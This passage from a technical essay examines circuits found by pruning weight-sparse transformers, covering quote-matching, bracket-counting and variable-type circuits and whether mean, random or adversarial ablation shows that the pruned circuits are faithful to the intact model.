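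xᵢ′ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ.

Turning a switch off therefore mean-ablates its node. The search adjusts the values of τ to minimise

L(τ) = task loss + λk, where k = Σᵢ mᵢ.

Here k is the number of nodes left on, and λ is the price of keeping a node.

Suppose one circuit has 12 nodes and a task loss of 0.15, and another has 200 nodes and a loss of 0.12. The search minimizes the task loss plus λ times the number of nodes. With λ = 0.0001, this sum is 0.1512 for the small circuit and 0.14 for the large one, so the large one is better by this measure. With λ = 0.001, the sums are 0.162 and 0.32, so the small one is better. The sums are equal when λ is about 0.00016. The researchers had to tune λ and several other settings for every model and task.

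Ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust the switches, because a step function is flat everywhere except at the jump. A tiny change in τᵢ from 0.2 to 0.201 leaves the switch on and the loss the same, so the gradient is zero. Gao and colleagues therefore kept the step function for running the model but used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when computing gradients:

∂L/∂τᵢ ≈ (∂(task loss)/∂mᵢ + λ) × s′(τᵢ),

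where s′ is the slope of the curve. The λ term always pushes τᵢ down. The other term pushes it up if the node helps with the task. A node tends to stay on if its contribution to lowering the loss is worth more than λ.

By default, every τᵢ starts close to 0.1, so all the nodes are on. With 180,000 nodes and λ = 0.0001, the size term starts at about 18, while a model that guesses between the two tokens has a task loss of only ln 2, or 0.69. At first, the search can reduce the total loss far more by deleting nodes than by improving predictions. This method found much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes that gradients rank as most important.

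When the search ends, the program looks for the number of nodes that brings the task loss to exactly the target, usually 0.15. That number sometimes differs a lot from the search's final k.

The target applies only to the average over prompts. A circuit could still meet it while getting one prompt in ten wrong, for example by giving the right token a probability of 99% on nine prompts and only 24% on the tenth. The search can therefore leave out parts that only matter for unusual prompts.

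Gao and colleagues summarise a model by the geometric mean of its circuits' edge counts across tasks. This gives tasks with very large circuits less influence than an ordinary average would. If one circuit has 10 edges and another has 1,000, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. The geometric mean is sensible for comparing models by ratios, but it can make a model's typical circuit seem smaller than its total number of edges would suggest.

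Some features of the method make the circuits larger. Each switch has the same setting for every prompt and token position, so the circuit has to include every node that is necessary for any of the prompts, whereas many earlier methods pick a new circuit for each prompt. The method also replaces each missing node's activation with its average over general training text. For example, a neuron that detects when code is inside a string would be active on every prompt in the quote task, but its average over all Python code would be much lower, so the circuit has to include that neuron if the task depends on it.

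Replacing activations with averages also reveals parts of a circuit that swapping activations between paired prompts can miss. In the task of choosing between `.add` and `+=`, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a swap would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name to the last token.

The counting rule also adds some nodes, because the mask treats a query channel and its matching key channel as two nodes even though they usually work together. Gao and colleagues write that they should have given each pair a single switch. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* tested this choice on models with a similar architecture, trained to predict steps in mathematical proofs. It compared circuits from groups of models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints. The groups ranked the same by relative circuit size whether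 or not queries and keys shared a node. The choice changes the counts, but it may not change which model has the smaller circuits.

The search also tends to leave behind a few nodes that do almost nothing. Gao and colleagues removed these themselves from the three circuits they studied by hand, so the quote circuit's count of 12 nodes is partly the result of manual work.

### Rescaling and tuning

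Pruned models often favor the right answer but with the wrong degree of confidence. Gao and colleagues correct for this by fitting a scale and a shift to the final logits. Suppose a circuit gives the right closing quote a logit only 0.5 higher than the wrong one. The right token then has a probability of 62%, and the loss is 0.47, far above the target. Multiplying the logits by 4 raises the difference to 2 and the probability to 88%. This lowers the loss to 0.13, so the circuit meets the target without any additional nodes.

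Rescaling can therefore hide the need for parts that amplify a weak signal. In the bracket circuit, for example, removing the last MLP block hurts predictions, but the researchers could drop that block if they scaled up the channel it reads from. They describe this as equivalent to rescaling the logits, and say it is unclear whether fitting the logits this way is justified in general. OpenAI lists one set of pruning runs with logit scaling and another without it, so it should be possible to measure the effect.

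The replication found a similar effect inside the model. The last normalisation step divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose the stream has a length of 10, with a component of 1 towards the right answer. If pruning cuts the length to 2 and the useful component to 0.5, the useful share rises from 10% to 25%, so the signal is stronger after normalisation even though the circuit has lost half of it. When the replication fixed the divisor at its value in the intact model, reaching a given loss took much larger circuits. These tests replaced missing activations with zero. Gao and colleagues used average activations instead, which keep more of the stream in place, so the effect on their circuits could be smaller.

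Neither kind of rescaling undermines the claim that a small transformer can do the task, since anyone building one could multiply its output weights by 4. Rescaling is a bigger problem for the claim that the intact model relies on the small circuit, because the intact model may need many more parts to produce a signal of the right strength.

Tuning could also favour small circuits. Pruning worked poorly with the first settings, so Gao and colleagues used a program called CARBS, which tries settings and uses the results to propose better ones. It made 256 attempts for each combination of model and task, in 32 rounds of 8, and the circuits were much better towards the end. One of the released sets of runs used 768 attempts.

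Such a large search can find a circuit that works by accident. There are about 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 12 nodes out of 180,000. If each attempt had a 1% chance of finding such a circuit, 256 attempts would find at least one about 92% of the time. The dense models received the same tuning, so the number of attempts alone cannot explain why their circuits were about 16 times larger. But a separate test is still needed to check whether the intact weight-sparse models use their small circuits.

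## The circuits for matching quotes, closing brackets and tracking a variable's type

Gao and colleagues studied three of the pruned circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. To check their description of a node, they changed its activation and looked at the effect on the output. Closing a string takes one lookup, closing a list takes a rough count, and tracking a variable's type takes two lookups in a row.

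### Closing a string

The circuit that chooses between `")` and `')` uses the first MLP block and a single attention head in layer 10.

The embedding of `("` puts a signal in one residual channel, and the embedding of `('` puts a signal in another. One neuron in the first MLP block reads the double-quote channel, and a second neuron reads the single-quote channel. Call their activations D and S. Both neurons write to two further channels. With the weights simplified to 1 and −1, these channels hold

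quote detector = D + S, and quote type = D − S.

A double quote gives D = 1 and S = 0, so both channels hold 1. A single quote gives D = 0 and S = 1, so the detector channel holds 1 and the type channel holds −1. At any other token, both channels hold 0.

Gao and colleagues refer to the quote detector and the quote type as neurons, but the numbers they give are for residual channels. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that, on ordinary Python code, one of the two neurons responds to double quotes and the other to single quotes.

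The head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query is positive and roughly the same whatever the last token is. If the score is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens, the softmax gives the quote a weight of 403/(403 + 9), or 0.98, and the head's average is 0.98 for a double quote and −0.98 for a single quote. The head writes this number to one more channel, which raises the logit of `")` if the number is positive and of `')` if it is negative. In a longer string the number shrinks but keeps its sign. With 249 other tokens, it would be about 0.62 or −0.62.

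The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The MLP block reads two channels, has two neurons and writes to two channels, which makes six nodes. The attention head reads two channels, uses one query, one key and one value channel, and writes to one channel, which makes the other six. Two edges lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, two lead into the key and the value, and one leads out of the value. The query has no edge because it is constant.

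Gao and colleagues tested the simplification that the query is constant by fixing it at one value for all of the training text. The loss rose by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token (all losses given so far are also in nats), compared with 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ when they set the query to zero. A constant query therefore keeps about 82% of the channel's benefit. The other 18% depends on the query varying, so on ordinary code the head does a little more than the circuit describes.

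The circuit alone may not handle code with two strings. Suppose `print('a')` comes before `print("hello`. If the query is constant and both opening quotes have the same key, the head gives them equal weight and averages −1 and 1 to get 0, which favours neither closing quote. A closed string would also keep affecting the head, since its opening quote is still in the text. But in the intact model, the layer's output to the final channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings, so other connections must be helping the model to ignore closed strings. Gao and colleagues picked this channel as an especially clean example, and not all the nodes in the circuit have such a consistent meaning on ordinary code.

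The neurons also have inputs that the task doesn't use. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim show four nonzero input weights for the double-quote neuron, only one of which is in the circuit. The rule they found for one of the other three covers double quotes in dictionary entries. Every string in the task opens with `("` or `('`, so the search can drop this weight without affecting the result.

One weight in the quote circuit makes a closing quote less likely while the string is still open. When the rule for this weight could refer only to the current token, the rule scored −0.98, below the pass mark of 0.75. When it could also refer to the previous eight tokens, it scored 0.83. The weight has a clear role, but part of that role is helping determine whether the string closes, and the task only tests which quote closes it.

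### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, the model must close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. The circuit estimates the list's nesting depth from the share of tokens so far that are opening brackets.

The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels. In layer 2, a value channel of one attention head adds these up, so it is active at every `[`. This head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so every token gets the same score and the softmax gives each of n tokens a weight of 1/n. The head's output is therefore a plain average:

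a = (number of opening brackets so far) / n.

The value a is 0.1 when one of 10 tokens is an opening bracket, and 0.2 when two are. The head writes a to a residual channel that Gao and colleagues label "list depth".

A head in layer 4 turns this number into a yes or no. It uses a as its query, and it has a strong attention sink, the learned number b that takes up attention when no token scores highly. Suppose for simplicity that every token has the same key, so that every score is 100a. The total weight on the tokens is then

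n·exp(100a) / (exp(b) + n·exp(100a)).

With n = 10 and b = 17.3, the total weight is 0.7% when a is 0.1 and 99.3% when a is 0.2, switching from low to high at a = 0.15. The head therefore adds almost nothing in a flat list and a strong signal in a nested one. This signal goes to a channel that makes `]]` more likely.

Gao and colleagues draw this circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges but describe the drawing as simplified. The steps above seem to need at least 6 edges: three into the first head's value channel, one out of it, one into the second head's query, and one from the second head to the output channel.

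### Where the bracket circuit should fail

The average depends on how long the text is and on brackets outside the current list. With a threshold of 0.15, the circuit should make two kinds of mistake:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (right) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |
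| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tested the first kind of mistake on the intact sparse model, using lists of up to about 70 elements. As the nested lists got longer, the probability of `]]` fell, and the model eventually predicted `]` instead. The activation of the "list depth" channel fell too, from roughly 0.275 to 0.1. Similarly capable dense models also fail on long lists.

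To cause the other kind of mistake, the researchers put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list of numbers. The model then closed the list with `]]`. They give only this example and don't report how often it works.

These tests are good evidence for the description of the circuit, because the search never used their inputs. The comment shows that brackets outside the list affect the answer, and the long lists suggest that the model averages the brackets instead of counting them. The long lists are weaker evidence on their own. A model might do badly on them because they are rare in its training data, and anything that declines with length will match the decline in accuracy. A more convincing test would be to raise the "list depth" channel artificially in a long list and check whether the model goes back to `]]`.

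The circuit is small partly because its method is crude. Unlike the hand-written program by Weiss and colleagues, it has no step that subtracts closing brackets. If this description of the circuit is complete, a finished list earlier in the code should cause errors just as a stray bracket does.

A more accurate method would not need many more parts. Suppose that one value channel counts each `[` as 1 and each `]` as −1, so that its average is the true depth divided by n. A second value channel could be 1 at the first token and 0 everywhere else, which gives an average of 1/n. A later part could then compute

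depth/n − 1.5 × (1/n).

This is positive for a depth of 2 or more and negative for a depth of 1, whatever the length of the text. At 20 tokens, it is 0.025 for a nested list and −0.025 for a flat one. The later part would have to be sensitive to small differences, and brackets in comments would still cause errors. But the change would add only a few nodes and edges, so the trained circuit's mistakes are no reason to think that accurate counting needs a spread-out circuit.

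### Tracking a variable's type

In the third task, an early line defines a variable as either a set, as in `current = set()`, or a string, as in `current = ""`. Much later, the code mentions `current` again, and the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

The model cannot find the variable's type with a single lookup from the last token, the second `current`. Matching the name leads to the first `current`, which does not hold the type because `set()` comes just after it and attention only brings in information from the same token or earlier ones. The token `set()` holds the type but not the variable's name, so the last token cannot be matched to it directly.

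Gao and colleagues believe that the model solves this with two attention heads:

1. A head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens and copies the name `current` to the position of `set()`. That position now holds both the name and the type.
2. A head in layer 6 uses the name at the last token as its query and the copied names as its keys. The names match at `set()`, so the head copies the type from there to the last token.

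Suppose the code also contains `label = ""`. After the first step, the position of `set()` holds "set, current" and the position of `""` holds "string, label". The query for `current` matches only the position of `set()`, so the head copies "set".

The first head uses one query-key channel and one value channel, and the second uses three query-key channels and two value channels. The published diagram is a rough outline and omits the individual weights, which the quote diagram includes. Gao and colleagues inferred the algorithm by inspecting the circuit, and they report no test on unusual inputs comparable to the long-list test. OpenAI describes the explanation as partial.

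The researchers also chose the easier of two versions of the task, in which the variable is always called `current`. In the other version, the name changes from one pair of prompts to the next. A circuit for the easier version only has to recognise one name. A general circuit has to tell many names apart, which requires them to produce different values in the channels that the second head compares, so it may need more than three channels. The circuit is evidence that a small set of parts can link a type to one name, but it may not work for variable names in general.

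### Connections to the rest of the network

A circuit may be small while its parts are also involved in much else. Gao and colleagues therefore counted all the edges that join each circuit's main parts to the rest of the network, including those that the circuit doesn't use:

| Parts | Number of parts | Edges to the rest of the network | Edges per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote circuit | 4 | 41 | 10 |
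| Bracket circuit, as drawn | 6 | 283 | 47 |
| Bracket circuit, parts left out of the drawing | 59 | 1,217 | 21 |
| Type circuit | 7 | 100 | 14 |

The quote circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges, few enough that someone could follow every connection and might find the circuit without any examples of the task. Gao and colleagues are optimistic about doing this for quotes, but they think it would probably be difficult for brackets and may be difficult for variable types. Someone starting from the six bracket channels would have to consider 283 edges, or 1,500 including the parts that the drawing omits.

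The type circuit has fewer edges than the bracket circuit, so the number of edges doesn't simply rise with the difficulty of the task. A difference between models can't explain this gap, because both circuits come from the same model. The quote circuit may have few edges partly because it comes from an older, smaller model.

These extra edges don't affect whether a circuit is sufficient, but they show that its parts have other connections and that the model may use those parts for other purposes. For instance, a dictionary entry and a function call both contain double quotes, so it makes sense for one neuron to serve both. This sharing is harmless because the neuron represents the same thing each time, but counting edges can't distinguish it from superposition.

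### Parts removed by hand

The 59 parts missing from the bracket drawing are 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP block. Gao and colleagues removed them because they seemed redundant, and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate.

The layer 3 attention channels mostly repeat what layer 2 does. One head in layer 3 averages the opening brackets again, and another copies the average from layer 2. Both add to the "list depth" channel. Suppose layer 3 always writes exactly twice as much to this channel as layer 2, such as 0.4 when layer 2 writes 0.2. A researcher could then delete layer 3's contribution and triple layer 2's, and the total would still be 0.6.

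This shortcut can hide superposition. Layer 3 might write twice the value from layer 2 plus a small signal about something else, and deleting layer 3 would delete that signal too. To check, the researchers replaced layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's and ran the otherwise intact model on general training text. The loss rose by 7 × 10⁻⁴ nats per token, compared with 4 × 10⁻³ when they set the contribution to zero. The linear function therefore preserves more than 80% of the benefit of layer 3's contribution.

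They did a similar check on the last MLP block, which amplifies the signal for `]]`. Replacing its output with a linear function raised the loss by 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2.69 × 10⁻⁴ for setting it to zero, so the linear function preserves about 78% of the block's benefit.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the redundancy is probably harmless. In each case, the linear function reproduces roughly four fifths of the deleted parts' benefit, which supports their conclusion, but it can't reproduce the rest. Averaging over all tokens may also understate the effect. If only one token in a hundred depended on layer 3's contribution, an average loss increase of 7 × 10⁻⁴ would mean an increase of 0.07 on those tokens, about half of the search's usual target loss.

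The size of the bracket circuit therefore depends on whether rescaling is allowed. The simplified version has six neurons and attention channels, and a transformer with only these parts and slightly different weights could do the task. The trained model, with its actual weights, uses about 65.

The quote circuit needed less work, and the researchers report no rescaling of individual nodes like that in the bracket circuit.

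### Concepts spread over several nodes

Gao and colleagues write that concepts in the sparse models are often still "smeared across a number of nodes which also perform other tasks", especially in circuits for more complex tasks, though much less than in dense models. The three residual channels for `[` may be a mild example, since one would be enough to signal an opening bracket.

The models may spread concepts across nodes because they are too narrow. They have thousands of channels, while sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's activations into individual features, often have millions of units. If a wider sparse model gave each concept its own node, that would suggest that limited width was the cause. If concepts were still spread across nodes, that would support the paper's other suggestion, that a little superposition is useful to the model.

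### Reducing each node to two values

Counting nodes treats them all as equally simple, but some carry more information than others. A node that is either on or off carries one bit. The "list depth" channel carries more because its exact value matters.

Gao and colleagues measured how much the circuits depend on exact sizes by restricting every node to two values. If x is a node's normal activation and l and r are the two values, with l the lower one, the restricted node gives

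l if x < (l + r)/2, and r otherwise.

They chose starting values for each node by trying cut-off points between its lowest and highest activations. They then phased in the restriction while adjusting l and r.

For a "list depth" channel with l = 0.1 and r = 0.2, any activation below 0.15 becomes 0.1 and the rest become 0.2. The model can still tell a flat list from a nested one. But the channel is 0 outside lists, and restricting it to two values would change that to 0.1, so the model could no longer tell a flat list from no list. Gao and colleagues mention a bracket node whose values have these three meanings. They also found key channels that grow steadily through the text, so that the head attends more to recent tokens.

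The restriction raised the average task loss from the usual 0.15 to between about 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model. This means the probability of the right token fell from 86% to between 78% and 61%. The researchers report that the models can still do many of the tasks under the restriction, but in some models the average performance is much closer to guessing than before.

Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights generally did better on this test. So did models of the same width with more nonzero weights, even though the extra weights make circuits larger. The results are noisy, but they suggest a trade-off between the number of nodes in a circuit and the amount of information in each node. A model with very few nonzero weights may use fewer nodes by storing information in the exact size of an activation. The bracket circuit seems to be an example, since it stores the nesting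 depth as a single number, which becomes unreliable when the text gets long.

A node that fails the test can still be easy to understand, like the one with three meanings. The results are therefore a reason to compare node counts carefully, but they don't by themselves show that the circuits are tangled.

### Whether a small part is enough

The quote-closing task gives the best support for the main argument's second premise, that a small part of the sparse model is enough to do the task. The circuit is published in full, with every node and edge. It does the task almost perfectly and has few connections to the rest of the network. The weakness of this evidence is that the task is narrow.

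A handful of parts is enough to close brackets if researchers may rescale some of them. Without rescaling, the trained model's own circuit is about ten times larger, though still small compared with the whole network, which has tens of thousands of neurons. Both versions use a rule that fails on long lists, so they work for the prompts in the task but not for closing lists in general.

The evidence is weakest for the circuit that tracks a variable's type. Seven attention channels appear to perform the main steps, but the published account is an outline and covers only one variable name. It supports the claim that the model uses a fairly small circuit for this task, but does not establish the circuit's exact size.

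For any of the three tasks, the intact model may work differently from its pruned circuit. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives reasons to doubt that pruned circuits in general work the way the intact model does.

The other 17 circuits are probably more complicated, because the researchers chose these three for their apparent simplicity. Across the sparse models of different sizes that Gao and colleagues compare, the average circuit has hundreds or thousands of edges, rather than nine. The researchers didn't clean up those circuits by hand, so some of the edges may have little effect.

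The circuits seem to get harder to explain as the tasks get harder, though three circuits from two models are too few to establish a trend. The quote circuit needed almost no simplification, the bracket circuit needed a lot, and nobody has fully explained the type circuit. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if all goes well. They also think such models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

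It is also difficult to tell a large circuit from a spread-out one on harder tasks. For brackets, researchers can estimate how small a circuit could be by writing a solution by hand, as in the example above. Nobody can write such a solution for a task like summarising a document, so the smallest known circuit would have to come from a trained model.

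## Whether the sparse model uses the small circuit

A pruned circuit is what remains after a search has switched off nearly all of a model. The third premise of the main argument is that the intact model relies on this circuit. For the argument to work, the model must need those parts and use few others for the task. If a model closes quotes with 12 nodes plus 90 others that the search discarded, its real circuit has about 100 nodes, and the count of 12 understates the circuit's size.

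### Deleting the circuit

Gao and colleagues support the premise with two ablation results. When they mean-ablate everything outside a circuit, the circuit still does the task. When they mean-ablate the circuit and leave the rest intact, the model does the task very badly. The circuits contain a tiny fraction of the model's nodes, so the model probably doesn't fail just because it has lost too much of the network.

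The deletion test rules out a second complete circuit for the task, because a sparse model that had one could still do the task after losing the first.

A circuit can pass the tests for both sufficiency and necessity and still leave out part of the mechanism. For example, a head might find the opening quote by matching a query to a key, then copy the quote type through a value channel. Pruning might remove the query and key because the value channel alone is enough on the task's prompts. The remaining circuit is sufficient, and it is also necessary because the intact model can't copy the quote type without the value channel. But it lacks the query and key that the intact model uses to find the quote.

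### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test. The researcher first writes a precise hypothesis about which parts of the model matter and what each one represents. The hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable. The researcher then swaps as many of these as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run, and measures how much worse the model does.

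There are two kinds of swap. If a channel only represents whether the opening quote is single or double, its activation on `print("hello` should be replaceable with its activation on any other prompt with a double quote. If a node doesn't matter for the task, its activation should be replaceable with its activation on any prompt at all.

Swapping in activations from a random prompt is a harder test of a circuit than using the average. Suppose a circuit makes the right quote's logit 2 higher than the wrong one's, and the nodes outside the circuit add 3 to this difference on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half. Mean ablation replaces their contribution with 0, so the circuit is always right. If the contribution comes from a random prompt instead, the difference is equally likely to be 5 or −1, and the circuit is wrong when it is −1. The model may have other parts that keep this variation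 from affecting the answer, and a circuit can pass the mean-ablation test without them.

Redwood Research also objects that an average may be a value the node never has. In the example, the contribution is always 3 or −3, but its average is 0. Mean ablation therefore tests a slightly different model from the one the researcher wants to explain.

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Their evidence on swaps between prompts that should be equivalent comes from restricting each node to two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. Such a swap can fail in the "list depth" channel. If the channel is assumed to represent "nested", its value can be swapped between a short nested list and a long one, but the value is lower in the long list, so the swap would change the answer. In early experiments, random activations in nodes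 outside the circuit were much harder to withstand than averages. The researchers think that full confidence in the circuits will require some version of causal scrubbing.

They also defend mean ablation, arguing that giving a model activations it never normally has should hurt its performance much more often than help it. Mean ablation should therefore tend to make circuits look worse than they are.

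This argument is reasonable for an ablation chosen at random, but the pruning search tries a huge number of ablations and keeps the ones that work. Even if only one in a million improves the score by accident, the search may find it.

### Four signs that pruning can mislead

In the replication study *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) looked for such accidents. Drori trained weight-sparse transformers on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks: continuing "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he", choosing "him" or "her" after a sentence with two names, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop. The weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense model, as in the original work, and the circuits looked interpretable.

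Drori turned the pronoun task into a nonsense task in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A model would not learn to write "when Leo went home, is" from ordinary stories. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of more than 95% for the right word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

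Some of the nonsense circuit may be genuine, since the model has to detect whether a name is male or female. But connecting that information to "is" and "when" serves no purpose in the intact model, so the search must have assembled the connection from parts that do something else. Drori had reason to expect this, because earlier work found that masking alone can make networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

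The difference between 10 and 30 nodes is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a real mechanism is easier to find than an accidental one and that very small circuits are less likely to be accidents. But the difference is only a factor of three, so a low node count alone doesn't show that a circuit is real.

One circuit for the real pronoun task uses a single attention head. In the intact model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit can still do the task because the head's value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so their average over all tokens still carries information about the name.

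This is a real case of the problem described above with the quote-copying head. Mean ablation might not prevent it, because if the search replaces every query and key with a constant, every token gets the same score and the attention is uniform again. However, adding a few query and key nodes might be enough to restore the pattern, so the complete circuit could still be compact.

**Nodes that change roles.** Drori compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning. In one circuit for the two-name task, a node has negative activations on female names, but in the intact model it has positive activations on male names. This could be a harmless shift. If the activations were 1 for male names and 0 for female names before pruning, and 0 and −1 afterwards, the difference between male and female names would be the same.

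Two other examples are harder to dismiss. In the pruned model, one node's activation at the last token depends on whether the first name is male or female, and the node suppresses "him" when the name is female. In the intact model, its activation at that token doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't have this role. Another node distinguishes questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the intact one. Both nodes have these roles only because the search changed their inputs.

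A similar change can happen when researchers prune a model to make it smaller. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons and examined a known circuit of 26 attention heads that completes sentences with the right name. All 26 heads were still there, but the heads that normally promote the right name now promoted the wrong one, and accuracy was 17.7%. A part that is present in both versions of a network may therefore not have the same function in both.

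**Wrong predictions about new prompts.** The two-name task has prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him" because Leo comes first. The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could do the task either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. These rules give different answers when the names have the same gender.

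Drori tested them on a model with 3,072 residual channels. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% when the genders were opposite and 81% when they were the same, so it must mainly match the pronoun to the first name. Drori then ran the pruning search 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits had the wrong rule, because they gave the right pronoun a probability of about 0 when the genders were the same.

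The wrong rule may exist in the intact model in a weak form. A probability of 89% corresponds to a logit difference of 2.1, and 81% to 1.45. The two rules agree when the genders are opposite and conflict when they are the same, so these figures would fit a model where the right rule contributes about 1.8 to the difference and the wrong rule about 0.3. This is only a rough estimate because the probabilities are averages, but it shows how a real but minor mechanism found by a search could be mistaken for the main one.

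The deletion test would show that such a model hardly needs the wrong rule, because removing the rule would leave a logit difference of 1.8, or a probability of 86%. The test would be less clear if the two rules shared parts, such as the nodes that detect the gender of a name.

The prompt design also helps. In the quote task, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the opening quote, so a circuit can't succeed by reading any other part of the text. In Drori's task, by contrast, the genders of both names changed together, so the search had no information that favoured the right rule.

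### The normalisation loophole

The wrong rule can pass as a good circuit only if something amplifies it. A loss of 0.15 requires a logit difference of about 1.8, six times the 0.3 estimated above. Much of this amplification can come from the model's last normalisation step, which scales up whatever remains when pruning shrinks the residual stream.

Drori closed this loophole by making the pruned model's normalisation steps divide by the same numbers as in the intact model. This made the circuits larger and had mixed effects on how well they handled new prompts. In the model with 3,072 channels, circuits for the two-name task did better on same-gender prompts than before. In a model with 1,024 channels, they did worse, which surprised Drori. The difference may be due to chance, because Drori tuned the search settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs. One model may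 have had lucky settings and the other unlucky ones. Drori still thinks fixing the normalisation is right in principle, but it clearly doesn't make the circuits faithful by itself.

### How far the criticism reaches

Drori's experiments differ from the original ones in ways that could make the circuits less faithful. Most importantly, Drori used zero ablation, which usually gives smaller circuits, and later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful. The models and tasks were also different, and Gao and colleagues may have avoided some of the problems by using pairs of prompts that differ in one place.

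None of this shows that the original circuits are faithful to the model. They come from the same kind of search, which selects for low task loss and small size without any comparison between the circuit's activations and those of the intact model. Their search also rescales the final logits, which is a second way to amplify a weak signal. The replication shows that a circuit can be small, easy to interpret and accurate while misrepresenting the model, so these qualities can't establish the third premise.

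Drori says that the results show a flaw in the pruning method and little about weight-sparse training. This seems right, because if the search picks the wrong 10 nodes, the intact model might still do the task with some other 10 nodes, or with 100. The replication removes a reason to believe the premise but doesn't show that the premise is false.

Deciding what belongs in the complete circuit is also difficult. Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was ablated, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most tokens and had no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects they just keep other activations in their usual range. A researcher could reasonably leave such nodes out of an explanation of how the model chooses a pronoun, so Drori doubts this overlap is the right measure of faithfulness.

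### Ablating only some of the other nodes

One remedy is to change how the test treats the nodes outside the circuit. The usual test ablates them all at once, which can hide parts whose effects cancel each other out.

Suppose four parts of a model contribute 3, 2, −1 and −2 to the logit difference between the right answer and the wrong one. The intact model's total is 2. A search could keep only the first part and ablate the rest, which would raise the total to 3. This circuit would have a quarter of the parts and a better score than the whole model.

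If the other three parts didn't matter, we could safely ablate any combination of them. But if we ablate only the part that contributes 2, the total is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, and the model performs at chance. The average total over all eight combinations is 2.5, so testing random combinations would usually miss the problem, while searching for the worst combination would find it.

Causal scrubbing might miss it too. Redwood Research's procedure replaces all the unimportant inputs to a given node with their values from the same random prompt. If two parts cancel on every prompt, they will still cancel after the replacement.

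The stricter ablations come from work on parameter decomposition, a method introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). The method splits a model's weights into components that add up to the original weights, aiming for only a few to matter for any given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) added random ablation, which reduces each unimportant component by a random amount so that any combination of reductions could be tested.

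*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) went further by using adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser searches for the most damaging combination of ablations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a dense four-layer model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active components, then pruned these to find the ones responsible for single predictions.

On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Ordinary pruning found six components that were enough to raise this to 0.895. The six formed two sensible pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting that a pronoun might follow "lost". But when the optimiser chose which of the other components to ablate, the probability fell below 0.0005. Pruning with random ablations gave 14 components, which did just as badly on this test.

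Pruning with adversarial ablations gave 150 components, which kept the probability at 0.443 even under the worst ablations the optimiser found. The six components were enough to promote "her", but not to suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else.

The researchers found a similar gap for closing an angle bracket; ordinary pruning kept 14 components and adversarial pruning kept 158. This example also shows that full ablation can give a very wrong estimate of a component's importance. Removing the components that write the output of the layer 1 attention block cut the intact model's probability for the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When the researchers removed these components from the 158 and fully ablated everything outside the graph, the probability stayed near 1. With adversarial ablation, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the intact model.

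Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects any method that finds circuits by masking everything else, including those used in much of the existing research. A warning sign is that their ordinary circuits often did better than the intact model, as in the example with four parts.

### How strict the test should be

An optimiser with complete freedom over what to ablate would reject good circuits too. For example, a model might have 10,000 unused parts, half of which add 0.01 to the logit difference and half of which subtract 0.01, so their total effect is zero. If the optimiser ablates all the positive ones, the rest subtract 50, which would overwhelm almost any circuit. But the unused parts weren't helping the model do the task, so it would be misleading to count all 10,000 as part of the circuit.

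When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they limit this by making the optimiser use the same ablations for a whole batch of prompts, so it has to find a flaw that affects many prompts and can't exploit accidental noise on a single one. They don't claim to know how strict the test should be. Their decomposition withstands about 20 steps of optimisation fairly well but breaks down completely by 160. They used only four steps when pruning for single predictions, so more than 150 components might be needed to withstand a stronger optimiser.

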